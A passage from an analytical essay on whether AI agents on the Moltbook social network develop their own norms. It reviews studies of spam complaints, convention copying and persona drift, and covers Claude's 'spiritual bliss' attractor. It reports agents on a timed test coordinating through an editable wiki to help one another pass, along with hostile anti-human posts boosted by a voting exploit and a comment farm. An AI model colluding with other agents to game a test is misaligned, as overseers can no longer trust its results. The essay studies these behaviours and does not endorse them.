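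The phrase "my human" is a simpler case. It appeared in 17% of the material before the shutdown. The site's own instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, so the phrase may not be slang that the agents invented, although it looks like it.

### Complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues looked for norms without choosing the topics in advance. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 larger submolts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear convention. In 130 of the submolts (69%), at least one group did.

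Some of these conventions were only a fixed block of code for creating a digital token, which is a shared format but not yet a norm. Posts containing this code made up 57% of the dataset and 96% of everything posted on one day in February.

The reaction to the token posts is better evidence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing tokens in unrelated submolts, and 305 of these were complaints. Some came from communities that the spam had never reached. Still, 305 complaints are very few among a million posts, and the study does not show that they stopped anyone. Agents also rarely downvote, though it is the easiest punishment available to them. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 0.31% of votes over eight months were downvotes.

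Feng and colleagues also compared what agents wrote with the personas in their profiles. They set a similarity threshold that only 5% of posts and comments would pass if paired with a random agent's profile. When paired with their own author's profile, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed. Over an agent's first week, the average similarity fell from 0.51 to 0.48, while random pairs typically scored 0.49. The researchers call this drift, but most agents' writing showed little of their persona to begin with. The simulated characters based on the World Values Survey also failed from the start to show their assigned values.

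### Agents that copy what is in front of them

Li and colleagues asked whether taking part in Moltbook changed what an agent wrote later. The average content of the site settled within days, but individual posts stayed varied, and agents were as likely to move away from the average as towards it. An agent's next posts moved no closer to its most popular earlier posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the popularity scores. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it. Feng and colleagues found that many agents posted more after their most popular post, but this finding concerns how much agents wrote, and an agent whose most popular post happened to come early would show the same pattern.

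It is odd that agents should share local conventions if they don't influence one another. A study of a different site suggests how both can be true. In June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and they began leaving notes there to help one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, compared what each agent wrote with what was visible when it wrote. For a choice between two forms, A and B, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed", they fitted this rule:

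probability of writing A = *μ*ᴀ + (1 − *μ*ᴀ − *μ*ʙ) × share of A in view

Here *μ*ᴀ is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and *μ*ʙ is the reverse. This is the two-norm model again, with *μ*ᴀ in place of *b* and *μ*ʙ in place of *a*. The two chances added up to 0.09 on average for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, and to 0.28 for habits such as capital letters and number formats. If each batch of agents read only what the previous batch wrote, ten batches would remove 96% of the gap between the starting mixture and the long-run one for habits, but only 61% for coined terms. The population soon returns to the model's strong habits, but whoever writes first can set the convention where the model has no habit.

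The agents copied mostly from the page they were editing, then from the list of recent edits, and very little from anything older, so each page was fairly consistent but pages differed from one another. Such copying could explain much of what happened on Moltbook. An agent posting in a submolt picks up the format it sees there, which produces local conventions. When it posts elsewhere, it copies something else or falls back on its own habits, so the earlier exchange doesn't affect what it writes. Nobody has tested whether agents copy moral rules in the same way.

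To develop, a culture also needs members who build on what others have made. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted replied to each other. In the eight-month data, even discussions with at least 25 comments typically went only three replies deep. When Li and colleagues posted questions about influential users and posts, agents gave no consistent answers and sometimes cited things that did not exist. The number of agents active each week also fell from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

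The human-like statistics do not contradict this. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post attracts comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. A feed that favours new posts could produce this pattern even if the readers learned nothing from each other. Language models are capable of cumulative culture, however. In *TerraLingua* (2026), simulated agents built institutions and extended one another's creations when the environment put them under pressure and gave them shared objects to work on.

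### Looking for a norm that no human group could hold

None of the norms in these studies is clearly outside the human moral range. People on forums complain about spam too. The agents on the wiki helped others like themselves through a test, as students sometimes do. The religion about lobsters has scripture, a god and hope of an afterlife, as many human religions do.

People have often called for the destruction of other groups, so even the manifestos against humanity are less alien than they look. They were also rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 646 posts hostile to humans and 13,644 friendly ones. The hostile posts' scores are not evidence of what agents approve of. One post, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset, and another post had explained how to exploit a flaw in the voting system. Three of the four top-scoring posts in Zhang and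 colleagues' list of attacks came from accounts that Li identified as part of a coordinated comment farm.

Moltbook differs most from human forums in its subject matter. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared its discussions with human ones on Reddit and found that they were less toxic and that agents often turned broad topics into discussions of AI identity or meaning. Agents can have this unusual preoccupation without having an unusual morality, though it might lead to one.

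Researchers could easily miss a norm that was outside the range of human norms. A search for words about religion or trade will find things that resemble human religion and trade. Grouping posts by similarity avoids that problem, but a person or a model still has to recognise the result as a rule. Feng and colleagues used a language model for this, and it had learned what rules look like from human text.

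Whether a rule counts as new also depends on how generally it is described. Suppose agents came to condemn anyone who edited another agent's memory file. No human society has had that rule, but it is close to rules against injuring or drugging people. A better candidate for a new rule would still look strange when described in general terms, such as a duty to defer to whichever agent had the shortest name. Researchers would first have to show that agents expected obedience and objected to violations, and that no agent's owner had asked for the rule. They could then teach it to groups of people and see whether it lasted, since its absence from the ethnographic record would be weak evidence that people could not sustain it.

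### Two copies of Claude

The best-known attractor in AI conversation appeared in a much simpler setting, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talked with almost no instructions. According to the system card, the report Anthropic published with the model in 2025, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with lavish thanks, Sanskrit words, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained for it.

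Whether conversations reached the bliss state depended partly on the setting. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching that state. But in automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached it within 50 turns. So conversations that began very differently could reach the same state, as one would expect of an attractor.

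For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Endings full of ecstatic affirmations and cosmic symbols occurred in 32% of conversations for Opus 4.1 but disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Instead, 66% of conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6, and 57% for Opus 4.6, shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish.

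In *Claude Finds God*, two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, discuss possible causes. Bowman favours the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that fine-tuning makes the model slightly inclined to be warm and curious, and each copy returns the other's warmth with a little added. If every reply were 5% warmer than the last, warmth would grow more than elevenfold over fifty replies. But on this account the conversations should have become ever more excited, and instead they went from philosophy to ecstasy and then to calm, near-empty messages. Fish was also surprised that the model exaggerated this tendency rather than any of its others.

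The training text must have supplied the Buddhist vocabulary, but it is less likely to explain why the attractor disappeared, unless the text changed a great deal between generations. The two-speaker setting cannot be the whole explanation either, because later models in much the same setting had conversations that ended differently. The most plausible source of the difference is therefore the training of Claude's character. But Bowman warns that comparing successive models is not a controlled experiment, because they differ in both their training text and their fine-tuning. A better test would be to run the same conversations with versions of one model that differ only in their character training.

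The bliss state is a mood and a set of themes rather than a moral rule, and neither copy had to act on anything it wrote. But it shows that a model can have a strong tendency that its developers did not intend and that becomes visible only after dozens of turns.

### Owners and unchanging models

Human influence on Moltbook extends well beyond occasional prompts. Owners write their agents' instructions, and about 17,000 people controlled the site's first 1.5 million registered accounts. Activity peaks during North American and European business hours. For a time, a security flaw also let people post as any agent they liked. An owner who writes instructions once can influence every comment the agent posts afterward, even though, as De Marzo and colleagues reply, nobody could have directed each of the site's nearly 20 million comments.

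The agents are also less independent of one another than their number suggests, because many share the same few underlying models. *AI-human hybrid conversations* reports an average similarity between comments of 0.225 for people on Reddit, 0.321 for agents on Moltbook and 0.458 in a simulation where one model played every participant.

Most importantly, talking does not retrain those models. An agent can save notes, but the model that reads them stays the same until the agent's owner switches to another. In terms of the two-norm model, conversations on Moltbook can show where the present values of *a* and *b* lead, but cannot change them as retraining could. The changes in how Claude's self-conversations end suggest that a new model can shift *a* and *b* considerably. If companies train future models on text from Moltbook, its conversations could affect the next generation of agents. Ideas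 that spread among AIs regardless of their effect on people, which Kulveit fears, would then have a way to persist.
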